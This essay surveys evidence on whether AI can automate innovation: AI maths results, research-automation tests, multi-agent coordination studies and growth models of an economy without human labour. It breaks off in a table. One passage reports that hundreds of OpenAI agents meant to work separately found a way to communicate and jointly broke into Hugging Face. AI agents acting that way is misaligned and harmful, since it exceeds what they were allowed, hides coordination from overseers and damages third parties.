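A common objection is that AI systems recombine what they were trained on and never have a really new idea. Two of the ten results OpenAI published from Astra in August 2026 seem to support this objection. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions, using an argument from a 2016 paper without credit. The other showed that some groups (sets whose elements combine according to certain rules) cannot be approximated in a particular way by simpler groups, and its key step joined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributes such results to great patience in assembling pieces rather than to any profound leap.

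But people also invent mostly by combining things. The first aeroplane joined a glider to a petrol engine. Both papers behind the result on groups had been public for seven years, and none of the specialists had combined them this way. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

Some later results look less like assemblies of existing ideas. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new and bizarre code, unlike the ones researchers in her field had been using. She had spent only one evening with the paper and could barely follow it, so the idea may still turn out to have an older source.

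Clark replies differently. Writing before the October results, he thought AI could not yet invent radical ideas but might not need them to automate AI research. Most progress in his field comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. As evidence on the other side, he notes that the program AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move in a 2016 game of Go, and that he had seen no machine show a more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since.

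How much this matters for growth depends on how far recombination can go. Every new result is another piece for later work to combine, so the supply of combinations may grow faster than anyone can use it. Or progress may need an occasional idea like quantum theory, which physicists could not have assembled from what was in their textbooks. One test would be to train a model only on texts from before such a discovery and see whether it could make the discovery. Solving an open problem is an easier test, but it does rule out the simplest form of the objection, that the model has memorised the answer.

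### From a discovery to something people use

Few sciences have anything like Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A biologist who thinks she has found a new enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, has to produce and test it. The need for experiments makes it harder to confirm a discovery and to say who made it.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. If so, Claude may have added a step to research that people had chosen and mostly done. To settle the matter, outsiders would need a record of what the group gave Claude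 and what Claude contributed. Until then, the case is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries in biology without people.

A correct discovery may also be far from any practical use. OpenAI's October release includes a method for multiplying very large numbers that beats a limit on running time mathematicians had been unable to break since the 1960s. Aaronson describes the new running time as roughly *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999, where *n* is the number of digits, while the old limit was *n* log *n*. For numbers with a billion billion digits, this would save less than a trillionth of the work, even if the new method had no extra overhead. The method will not make anyone's computer run faster, though it may still teach mathematicians a great deal.

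Another result in the release shows that quantum computers could carry out any operation of a certain kind if they had the right helper function, but it gives no efficient way to build one. Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be. *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), a report by the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, explains that even a correct disproof wouldn't automatically provide faster methods for the practical tasks involved.

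AI systems have been most successful at putting ideas into use in software, where the same agent can write, test and install an improvement. Clark writes that most of the people he meets at leading AI companies now program entirely through AI systems. He expects delays wherever fast digital work depends on slower physical processes, such as drug trials. A model might propose a promising drug in an afternoon, but testing it could still require following patients for five years. Better predictions could reduce the number of failed trials, but they could replace trials altogether only if regulators and doctors came to trust them.

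### Research inside AI companies

AI research is mostly software, so it avoids many of these delays. Karnofsky's loop of ideas and copies would also have to start there. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a small program that trains a language model. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

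People do better than agents on PostTrainBench, in which agents further train small language models to improve the models' scores on other benchmarks. The best agents scored between 25% and 28% in spring 2026, while versions trained by human experts scored 51%. In both tests, someone else had chosen the agents' goal and a number to measure it by.

Anthropic also tried agents on a less settled question, scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. A researcher gave a team of agents a direction, and the agents came up with methods that beat a baseline designed by Anthropic's staff. The experiment was small, and the methods had not carried over to a production model. How impressive the result is also depends on how much work people had put into the baseline.

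*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions of two papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was similar. Two projects are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may favour their own approach. But the result fits the pattern in mathematics, where AI systems do the technical work well but people doubt the value of much of their output.

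OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people had intervened in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026). A system that needs help that often can still save researchers a lot of time, but it couldn't keep a laboratory going without them.

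Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. Those ratings may be inaccurate, especially if the project log includes every line of code but not the conversation in which somebody had the idea.

The share of projects that agents lead could grow this rapidly even if, as Naam reads OpenAI's internal data, their performance on real research tasks has improved slowly. A company can give its agents many more small projects while the hardest project they can reliably finish stays about the same. Whether research can be done without people depends more on the hardest projects agents can finish than on the share they lead.

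Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He bases this largely on the engineering results and says it is not yet clear how much of the research itself AI can automate. His company stands to gain if investors believe him, which is a reason to rely more on the tests he cites than on his estimate.

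### Choosing what to work on

Of the four parts of innovation, choosing problems has the weakest evidence, because people chose the problems in nearly all of these cases. Bloom selected the Erdős problems from questions Erdős had thought worth asking. The NeurIPS authors supplied the questions for Kirgis's agents, and a researcher at Anthropic set the direction for the work on oversight. OpenAI says of its automated intern that "people still set our research priorities". AI systems bring ideas into use every day in software, but the evidence that they can do so elsewhere is also thin.

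OpenAI's October release may include problems that the model posed itself. Several mathematicians suggested this to Scientific American, saying that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release contains the first large collection of problems chosen by a machine. Experts could then rate these against problems chosen by people, without knowing which were which.

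So far, AI efforts often follow human researchers' choices about what to work on. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), complains that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions. That would hurt mathematics and deprive AI companies of one way to learn what is worth trying.

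AI systems might learn to choose good research questions, but training them to is difficult because it may take decades to find out whether a question was worth asking, whereas a proof can be checked right away. Karnofsky suggests training one system on old papers and how often scientists later cited them, so that it can predict from the text of a new paper whether the paper makes an original contribution. Its predictions could then guide the training of other systems. However, citations are an imperfect measure of value. Scientists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity in peas for more than thirty years, and a system trained on citations in 1890 would have steered researchers away from genetics.

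Choosing problems well matters less when each attempt takes little time and money. OpenAI could pose 4,000 problems, publish the successes and discard the rest, and a software company can try a thousand small changes overnight and keep the ones that help. But a drug company can't run 4,000 clinical trials to see which drugs work, and a government can't build ten kinds of fusion reactor at full size. A system that solved every problem it worked on but chose those problems badly could spend years and billions of dollars on drugs that nobody needs.

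## Whether many AI agents can work as an organisation

Taking a drug through trials or building a fusion reactor requires thousands of people, none of whom understands the whole project. To do this without people, AI agents have to be good chemists or engineers individually, and they also have to divide the work, pass on what they learn and notice when two parts don't fit together. This capability, called coordination, lets the members of a group stay productive as the group grows.

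Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well AI agents coordinate. Groups of agents often do no better than one agent given the same resources, though some carefully designed groups do much better.

### Abilities that no member has

An aircraft company can design an airliner that no single engineer could design alone. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI might develop in a similar way. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services that each do a limited task than from one agent that does everything.

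In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills and tools. In their example, four agents together can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and a fourth assigns these jobs and writes the summary.

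The example is limited evidence that many agents can work as an organisation, because the group's ability comes entirely from its members' different tools. A single agent that could search, read filings and run code could write the report by itself, and many current agents can do all three.

Other limits on a single agent are harder to remove. The design files for an airliner would not fit in one model's context window, however many tools it had. Speed can also matter. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if one agent needs a week to make it. In such cases, even a group of identical copies could do what no single copy could. Cost is another reason to form groups. Tomašev and colleagues point out that businesses often choose a cheap model that is good enough over the best one, so they expect a market of many specialised agents.

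A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network of agents that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities. This test is fair only if the single agent gets the same tools, time and computing as the group, and many studies of AI teams don't compare them on equal terms.

They would also count a patchwork that includes people as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and manage the work but hire people for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. But its growth would still depend on human labour if any of those jobs were essential tasks.

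### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents the most detailed economic model of AI organisations. The model distinguishes competence, which is how good an agent is at tasks, from coordination, which determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows.

Their main example is an economy where every product requires both coding and writing. A coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm's competence *L* is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills *a* and *b* in the two tasks:

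*L* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

This kind of average stays low if either skill is low. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8. In a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers, the average skill in each task is 5, so the firm's competence is also 5. An AI system with a skill of 4 in both tasks would be more competent than any of these people working alone, but less competent than a coder and a writer together. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of combining different people "mosaic intelligence". It is one reason a machine that outscores individuals on a test might not replace the firms they work in.

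A firm with *m* workers and total output *F* has an output per worker of

*F*/*m* = *L* × e^(φ*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^*y* × 1/(1+*m*),

where *y* is the workers' average coordination. The exponential represents the gain from dividing work more finely, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The number φ sets the size of this gain, and is 1.75 in the example. The factor (1+*m*)^*y* represents what workers gain by building on each other's work. Dividing by 1+*m* represents the cost of spreading their attention over more colleagues.

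If *y* is below 1, attention costs eventually outweigh everything that another colleague adds. The best size is where output per worker stops rising. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to *m* to zero gives φ/(1+*m*)² = (1−*y*)/(1+*m*), so

best size = φ/(1−*y*) − 1.

Doubling every worker's competence doubles output but leaves the best size unchanged, because competence doesn't appear in this formula. A small improvement in coordination can make the best size much larger. The table shows the best size for several levels of coordination, with output per worker for a firm whose competence is 5.

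| Coordination *y* | Best size | Output per worker at best size | Output per worker in a firm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.97 | About 57 | 24.7 | 23.3 |
| 1.05 | None | Keeps rising | 40.6 |

Above 1, workers gain more from each additional colleague than they lose in attention, so a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call agents above this threshold "supercooperative". They place most of the people in their example at 0.75.

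The economy could still grow if agents stayed below the threshold. In the model, at a coordination of 0.75, a thousand workers produce about 5,100 units in one firm but about 13,800 in firms of six, so the industry can expand by adding small firms. This works because a small firm in the model can make the whole product. Six agents might write and sell a simple phone game, but they couldn't design an airliner, so poor coordination would limit large projects much more than small ones.

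Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is a little "ad hoc", and the exact sizes depend on the value they chose for φ. But they show that the threshold holds in a wide class of models. If a large AI firm's output grows less than proportionally with its size, a growing market fills up with many firms. If it grows more than proportionally, nearly all output ends up in firms as large as the market.

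### Four kinds of AI in the model

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are bad at both coding and writing, but their coordination is 0.97. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone, less than anyone else, but earns 2.41 in a firm by making six specialists more productive.

Imas and colleagues then add AI, which firms can copy as often as they like at a cost of 1 per copy. Firms can sell in a market so large that more output never lowers the price, or in a small one that soon fills up. The results depend on which of four kinds of AI is available:

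| Kind of AI | Competence | Coordination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least average, but not above the best people at every task | At least average, but below 1 | AI firms have about seven copies. All 14 people keep working but earn less. |
| Supercompetent AI | Above every person at both tasks | At most 1 | AI firms still have about seven copies. Coordinators work with AI and earn more than specialists. |
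| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best people at every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm serves the large market. Specialists keep working in the small one, but some coordinators lose their jobs. |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above every person at both tasks | Above 1 and above every person | One giant AI firm serves the large market. Specialists still work in the small one, but the coordinators don't work. |

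Supercompetent AI makes production cheaper but doesn't lead to larger firms, while supercooperative AI can take over the large market with only modest skill at the tasks themselves. The survival of specialists alongside superintelligence is less reassuring than it sounds, because Imas and colleagues consider only AI that has just reached that level, not AI that keeps improving.

AI can also displace workers gradually or suddenly. In one version of the example, people and AI work in the same firm, and AI's coordination stays at 0.96. As AI's skill in both tasks rises from 3 to about 3.3, the firm gradually reduces its specialists from 4.58 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker). In another version, people and AI work in separate firms, and AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination improves. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and the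 number of employed specialists drops suddenly from twelve to zero.

Whether AI replaces people gradually or all at once depends on how much a mixed team gains. When people and AI have complementary skills, mixed firms do best and replace people a few at a time. When mixing them mainly makes a firm harder to coordinate, people and AI end up in separate firms, and a small improvement in AI can put all the human firms out of business at once. In the example, this happens well before AI is supercooperative, so sudden job losses would not be a sign that giant AI firms had become possible.

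Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They think regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over a real market. The model also reduces coordination to one number for each agent, but real agents might coordinate well on software, where they can test whether two parts fit, and badly on a legal dispute, where they can't.

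The paper cites some evidence that fits the model, such as a finding that start-ups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than similar firms. The model predicts smaller firms when AI improves in competence but not in coordination. But these start-ups could also be smaller simply because software does some of the work, so the finding only weakly supports the part of the model about coordination.

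### Why copies might coordinate better than people, or worse

Human organisations get harder to run as they grow. A team of six has 15 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, while a team of 60 has 1,770. Imas and colleagues give three reasons why this causes trouble: people have limited attention and memory, much of what they know is hard to put into words, and each has personal goals, such as a promotion.

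Copies of one AI model might avoid much of this. They have the same weights, or internal settings, so they understand instructions in much the same way. A copy that takes over a project can receive everything the previous copy read and wrote, including all the code and unfinished calculations, whereas a human engineer might get some notes and an hour's conversation. Developers can also give every copy the same goal. Tomašev and colleagues add that one coordinating agent could communicate directly with every member, so the organisation would need fewer layers of managers.

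A copy can take over another's full working state, however, only if that state fits in its context window. It can't take over the full states of a thousand other agents at once, so someone or something has to decide what to leave out. Human managers have the same problem, even if the agents can read much faster.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a firm asks thirty agents whether a bridge design is safe. Their agreement is strong evidence if their errors are independent, but if they are copies that all overlook the same kind of flaw, thirty approvals may be little stronger evidence than one.

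Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure how much independent evidence a group provides. (The engineer Max Ringelmann found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone.) They use a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective size = *N* / (1 + (*N*−1)ρ).

Here *N* is the number of agents and ρ measures how strongly their answers are correlated. At ρ = 0, thirty agents count as thirty. At ρ = 0.8, they count as 1.24, and no number of agents could count as more than 1.25.

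The experiments used groups of up to thirty agents, mostly running on small models that anyone can download. Each agent answered a question, saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. By a related measure, based on how varied the final answers were, thirty debating agents counted as about 1.2 agents on difficult multiple-choice questions. On difficult arithmetic problems they counted as about 1.8, while agents that reviewed only their own answers counted as about six.

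Low diversity isn't always bad, since thirty agents that all know the answer should agree. But Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar ceiling when they looked at which agents were right or wrong. Debate also added little accuracy. Having an agent reconsider its own answer improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and seeing other agents' answers changed that improvement by no more than three points.

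Of the changes tested, only mixing different models raised the ceiling. Copies are therefore at a disadvantage in checking each other's work, because an agent's copy is likely to miss the mistakes the agent made. An organisation might do best with copies for work that requires shared understanding and a different model for inspection, though it would lose some of the easy communication between copies.

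### Groups compared with single agents

Two studies from 2025 are often cited as evidence that AI agents coordinate badly. One, by Cemri and colleagues, traced and classified the failures of multi-agent systems. Imas and colleagues report that the systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they passed work on, or did not check it properly. The systems were therefore unreliable, but a single agent might have failed at many of the same tasks.

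Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. Teams helped on some kinds of task, but adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Groups without a coordinator could amplify an early error up to 17.2 times, because agents built on each other's mistakes without checking them.

Kim and colleagues also used these results to develop a formula for predicting when adding agents would help. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports that the formula explained only about 37% of the variation in data it had not been fitted to. So even a study this large gives limited guidance about a new task or team.

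A group of agents often does more computation than the single agent it is compared with, which can make teamwork look better than it is. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed much of this advantage by giving single agents and groups the same budget of thinking tokens, the words and pieces of words a model writes while working out an answer. The questions required linking several facts, such as finding where an author studied and then when that university was founded.

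They tested four models, comparing a single agent with five ways of organising a group, including debates, specialised roles and a chain in which each agent did one step. With 100 thinking tokens, the chain averaged 36.4% correct and the single agent 29.0%, but neither had enough tokens to reason usefully. With 500 tokens, the chain averaged 37.6% and the single agent 39.0%. At every budget above the lowest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

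Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything a single agent has read and written, and *M* is a message based on *C*, then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A note can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from, and it may leave something out. So an agent that makes perfect use of the full material can always do at least as well as one that sees only a colleague's note.

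The theorem doesn't guarantee that real agents will use the full material well. When Tran and Kiela masked or replaced enough of the words in the text, groups caught up and sometimes did better. They also gave groups no credit for finishing sooner, and most of their test questions needed far less reading than a large engineering project does.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents based on the same model. The agents discussed each question for three rounds, and then the first agent gave the final answer. As the group grew, accuracy fell with small models and often rose at first and then fell with larger ones. On logical reasoning, eight agents based on the larger Llama model scored 27 percentage points lower than one agent.

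Since every agent read the whole conversation, larger groups also had more text to read. To test whether this caused the decline, Li and colleagues added filler so that groups of all sizes read the same amount. A larger Qwen model then answered 61% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. They conclude that the problem is coordination, not the length of the text. But there were only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the scores represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, and differences that small could easily be chance.

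Experiments by the philosopher Toby Ord from September 2026 provide the closest comparison to the coordination number in the economic model. Imas and colleagues summarise his results as showing that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. On that estimate, a hundred times as many agents would produce about 9 to 23 times as much, well short of the hundredfold increase that would put them at the threshold of 1. With φ at 1.75, the best firm size would be two to five agents.

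Imas and colleagues acknowledge that these figures probably understate the value of a group, because they leave out the value of finishing sooner. A company with a security flaw might pay for a hundred agents to find it in an hour, even if one agent could find it in a day for a tenth of the cost. To track progress, Imas and colleagues recommend testing how output changes with the number of identical copies of an agent while keeping the computing per copy fixed.

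Most of these studies used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Better models might coordinate better, but each would also do more on its own, and Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to help less as the underlying model improved.

### When splitting the work helps

Anchan and Sen explain convincingly why teams help on some tasks and hurt on others. A single agent's context fills up during a long job, which makes mistakes more likely. They call this the attention tax. Passing the job to a fresh agent avoids it but adds a handoff tax, because the note to the next agent may leave out something important.

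They illustrate this with a ledger in which an agent has to reconcile one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. A fresh agent gets about 1% of transactions wrong, but by the hundredth transaction a single agent gets 19% wrong. A handoff note takes up 300 tokens, and each handoff has about a 2% chance of ruining the result. With these figures, the chance of getting the whole ledger right is:

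| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 16% |

On a short ledger, a handoff between agents does more harm than good. Splitting the work starts to help at eight transactions and helps a great deal by fifty. If the single agent's accuracy didn't fall as its context filled up, splitting would never help, and this is the case to which the argument from information theory applies.

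The figures in this example are invented, but Anchan and Sen tested the idea on a real model. They measured how quickly one agent's accuracy fell and how much each handoff reduced accuracy, then predicted that splitting a ledger among agents, with five transactions each, would start to help at about ten transactions. At 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the group did better than the single agent, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested only one task and one model, and no shorter ledgers, so they confirmed that the group does better on long jobs but not where its advantage begins.

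The most extreme success in splitting work among agents came on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. As Anchan and Sen describe, Meyerson and colleagues had agents complete a million-step version without an error. Each agent saw only what it needed for one move, and several agents voted on each move. This is strong evidence that a group can be far more reliable than its members. But the puzzle divides neatly into moves, and the researchers knew exactly what information each move required. Few real projects meet these conditions. An engineer who changes a wing, for example, may not know which other teams need to hear about it.

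Groups can also help when nobody knows in advance where to look. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents search for the same answer in parallel. After each stretch of work, a separate small model recorded what each agent had found, tried and ruled out. Other agents could read these notes and ask for details, so if one agent had already searched a company's annual reports without success, another could look elsewhere.

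Two DeepSeek agents sharing notes in this way found the answer to 71.2% of difficult web-search questions. One agent alone found 56.2%, and two agents that divided the search and combined their results at the end found 59.0%. Averaged over three tests, the agents sharing notes scored 65.0, the single agent 56.0, and the agents that divided the search 57.3.

Comparing the two pairs is fairer than comparing a pair with a single agent, because a pair has twice as many chances to search. The two pairs still didn't use equal computing, because Hu and colleagues had trained the note-taking model specially for its job. But both pairs had the same search tools, so the large gap between them on web search suggests that sharing discoveries during the work is much more useful than combining them afterwards.

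### Who organises the agents

People designed the organisation of most of the successful groups. Jwalapuram and colleagues, whose results Anchan and Sen report, tried six systems that assemble teams of agents automatically. In almost every case, the systems did worse than asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which often cost less than a tenth as much. But when an expert decided how to divide a task with a lot of background material, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. The automatic systems had failed at the same task because they lacked a good division of labour, even though the models already had the skills they needed.

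Many agents can now work on a software project with very little supervision. One engineer supervised about 50 AI workflows that ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A port is well suited to this because the old program shows what the new one should do, and tests can compare them. The case shows how much work one person can oversee, but not that the workflows could have organised the project without the engineer.

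In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and together broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that large groups of agents can coordinate on something nobody asked for. Getting them to organise themselves for a chosen purpose is harder. In an interview cited by Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to individual agents working for longer.

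OpenAI's researchers have also found that agents trained in groups easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the job. This is plausible if teamwork helps only once several agents are good at it. An agent that writes a careful note loses time, and the note helps nobody if the others haven't learned to read it. Training that rewards early results would then favour agents that ignore each other, even if a well-organised group could eventually do much better.

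## When growth stops depending on human labour

An economy run by AI agents would still depend on people if a single essential task required a human worker, however well the agents coordinated. Economists can't observe an economy without workers, so they build models of one to try to work out when this dependence would end. They reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about how well machines can make up for a shortage of people.

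### Where human work sets the limit

Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which output requires physical capital and cognitive work. Physical capital includes machinery, buildings, robots and computers. Cognitive work is deciding what the machines should do, and both people and AI can supply it. If the two have equal weight, the total is

*C* = (½*H*^*r* + ½*A*^*r*)^(1/*r*),

where *H* is human work, *A* is work by AI, and *r* sets how easily one can replace the other. They are complements if *r* is below zero and substitutes if it is above zero.

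When human work is 1, this formula produces the figures in the earlier comparison of complements and substitutes. If *r* is −1 (an elasticity of one half), the formula simplifies to 2/(1/*H* + 1/*A*). As AI work increases, 1/*A* shrinks towards zero but 1/*H* stays at 1, so cognitive work can never exceed 2. If *r* is 0.5 (an elasticity of two), the formula becomes ((√*H* + √*A*)/2)², which grows without limit as *A* increases.

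To see whether this economy depends on human labour, suppose AI's work is 100 and *H* falls from 1 to zero. When *r* is −1, cognitive work drops from 1.98 to zero. When *r* is 0.5, it drops from 30.25 to 25 and can then resume growing.

A shortage of physical capital can hold back growth in both cases. Growiec and colleagues treat capital and cognitive work as complements, because a thousand brilliant drivers can do little with one digger. If output is 2/(1/*K* + 1/*C*), where *K* is capital and *C* is cognitive work, then one unit of capital and 30.25 units of cognitive work produce only 1.94 units of output. If capital also rises to 30.25, so does output. But where people and AI are complements and cognitive work can't exceed 2, output can't exceed 4, even with unlimited capital and AI.

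The scarce input also earns most of the income. If AI can do only some essential tasks, its share of income rises at first, then falls towards zero because people are scarce and AI is plentiful. If AI can do all of them, Growiec and colleagues expect the shares of both people and AI software to approach zero. Software is easy to copy onto another computer, so the owners of computers and robots would receive nearly everything. AI companies' income could boom in either case, so a boom is a poor sign that the economy no longer needs workers.

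### After AI can do every bottleneck task

Restrepo works out what follows once AI can do all bottleneck work. In his model, the amount of a task that gets done is

*x* = *l* + *q*/*c*,

where *l* is the work people do, *q* is the compute that the economy devotes to the task, and *c* is the compute it takes to match one worker. If no machine can do a task, *c* is infinite. AGI, in his sense, makes *c* finite for every task, though it may still be very large.

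In a small example, an economy has 100 workers who can either design machines or repair them. Each unit of output requires one unit of design work and one of repair work. AI needs one unit of compute to match a designer and four to match a repairer.

| What AI can do | Compute | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Design only | 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
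| Design and repair | 1,000 | 280 | 0.80 | 29% |
| Design and repair | 10,000 | 2,080 | 0.80 | 4% |
| Design and repair | 100,000 | 20,080 | 0.80 | 0.4% |

When AI learns to design, all the workers switch to repairs and output doubles. Output then stops growing because there are only 100 repairers. Extra compute is worthless, so the workers receive all the income. Once AI can also do repairs, five units of compute produce one unit of output, and a worker is worth the four units of compute he saves. Output is (*Q* + 400)/5, where *Q* is total compute, and the wage stays at 0.80 while the economy grows.

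With 100,000 units of compute, output would fall from 20,080 to 20,000 if everyone stopped working. It would then keep growing as fast as compute. Restrepo proves that, in general, output comes to grow as fast as compute, wages approach the value of the compute needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

In the example, wages fall from 1.00 to 0.80 when AI learns to do repairs. Restrepo finds that workers face a sudden drop like this if compute is plentiful and AI learns the last task they can do. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when they have compute to spare. Some workers' wages still fall for a time, but total wages rise throughout.

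He also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. A representative group of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less outside the zone than in it, the economy could gain if they moved there, but a competitive economy would already have made every such gain. The argument holds only if people don't compete with AI for other scarce resources. If the zone needed farmland and AI companies could pay more for it, the zone's residents could end up poorer.

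Restrepo's results also depend on several other assumptions:

- AI can do all work, including physical work and care, given enough compute and, where the task needs them, energy and machinery.
- Compute grows without limit, for reasons outside the model.
- Doubling every input doubles output.
- Markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute receive what they add to output.

The assumption about compute matters most for growth. The model shows that more compute would produce more output, but it doesn't show who or what would build the additional chips and power stations.

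The labour share could also take years to collapse after AGI arrived. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) estimates that the Nvidia chips available in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. This assumes software as efficient as the brain and uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation. The world has roughly 800 times as many people. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, virtual researchers would match the human population in about eight years, or in more than 13 if the brain performs a hundred times as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate.

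### Why research needs ever more researchers

So far, growth has come from adding compute to methods that stay the same. Innovation improves the methods. Economists often describe it with an equation of this form:

*g* = *kR*^*λ* / *Z*^*δ*.

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *R* is the number of researchers, *Z* is the level of technology and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and is below one if they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *δ* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

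If the number of researchers stays the same, technology keeps improving but *g* falls, because *Z* rises. To keep *g* constant, *R*^*λ* must grow as fast as *Z*^*δ*. In the long run, the growth rate of technology therefore equals *λ*/*δ* times the growth rate of the number of researchers.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured how research effort and technology had grown, and Trammell and Korinek report their estimate of *λ*/*δ* as about one third. At that ratio, each time technology doubles, the world needs eight times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate. The population can't grow that quickly for long. Even if every adult became a scientist, the number of scientists could then grow only if the population did.

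Machine researchers could multiply much faster, since a richer economy can build more of them. Suppose the stock of machines grows in proportion to technology. Then *R* rises with *Z*, and the equation becomes

*g* = *k*′*Z*^(*λ*−*δ*),

where *k*′ is another constant. If *λ* is greater than *δ*, every advance pays for enough new researchers to speed up the next one. If *λ* is smaller, progress slows even though machines do all the research. With a ratio of one third, a doubling of technology would double the number of machine researchers, but research would need eight times as many.

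Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude that automating research alone might not sustain growth if the population stopped growing. If the population keeps growing, automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate only from one third of population growth to one half. Growth could still surge at first, as companies put more computers to work on research. But with a ratio of one third, ten times as much research effort would eventually leave technology only about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

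Automating production as well makes acceleration much easier, because machines can then build more machines without waiting for workers. The table, derived from conditions in Trammell and Korinek's review, shows how high *λ*/*δ* must be for growth to keep accelerating with a constant population.

| What machines do | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| All research, but production needs labour and machines in fixed proportion | Above 1 |
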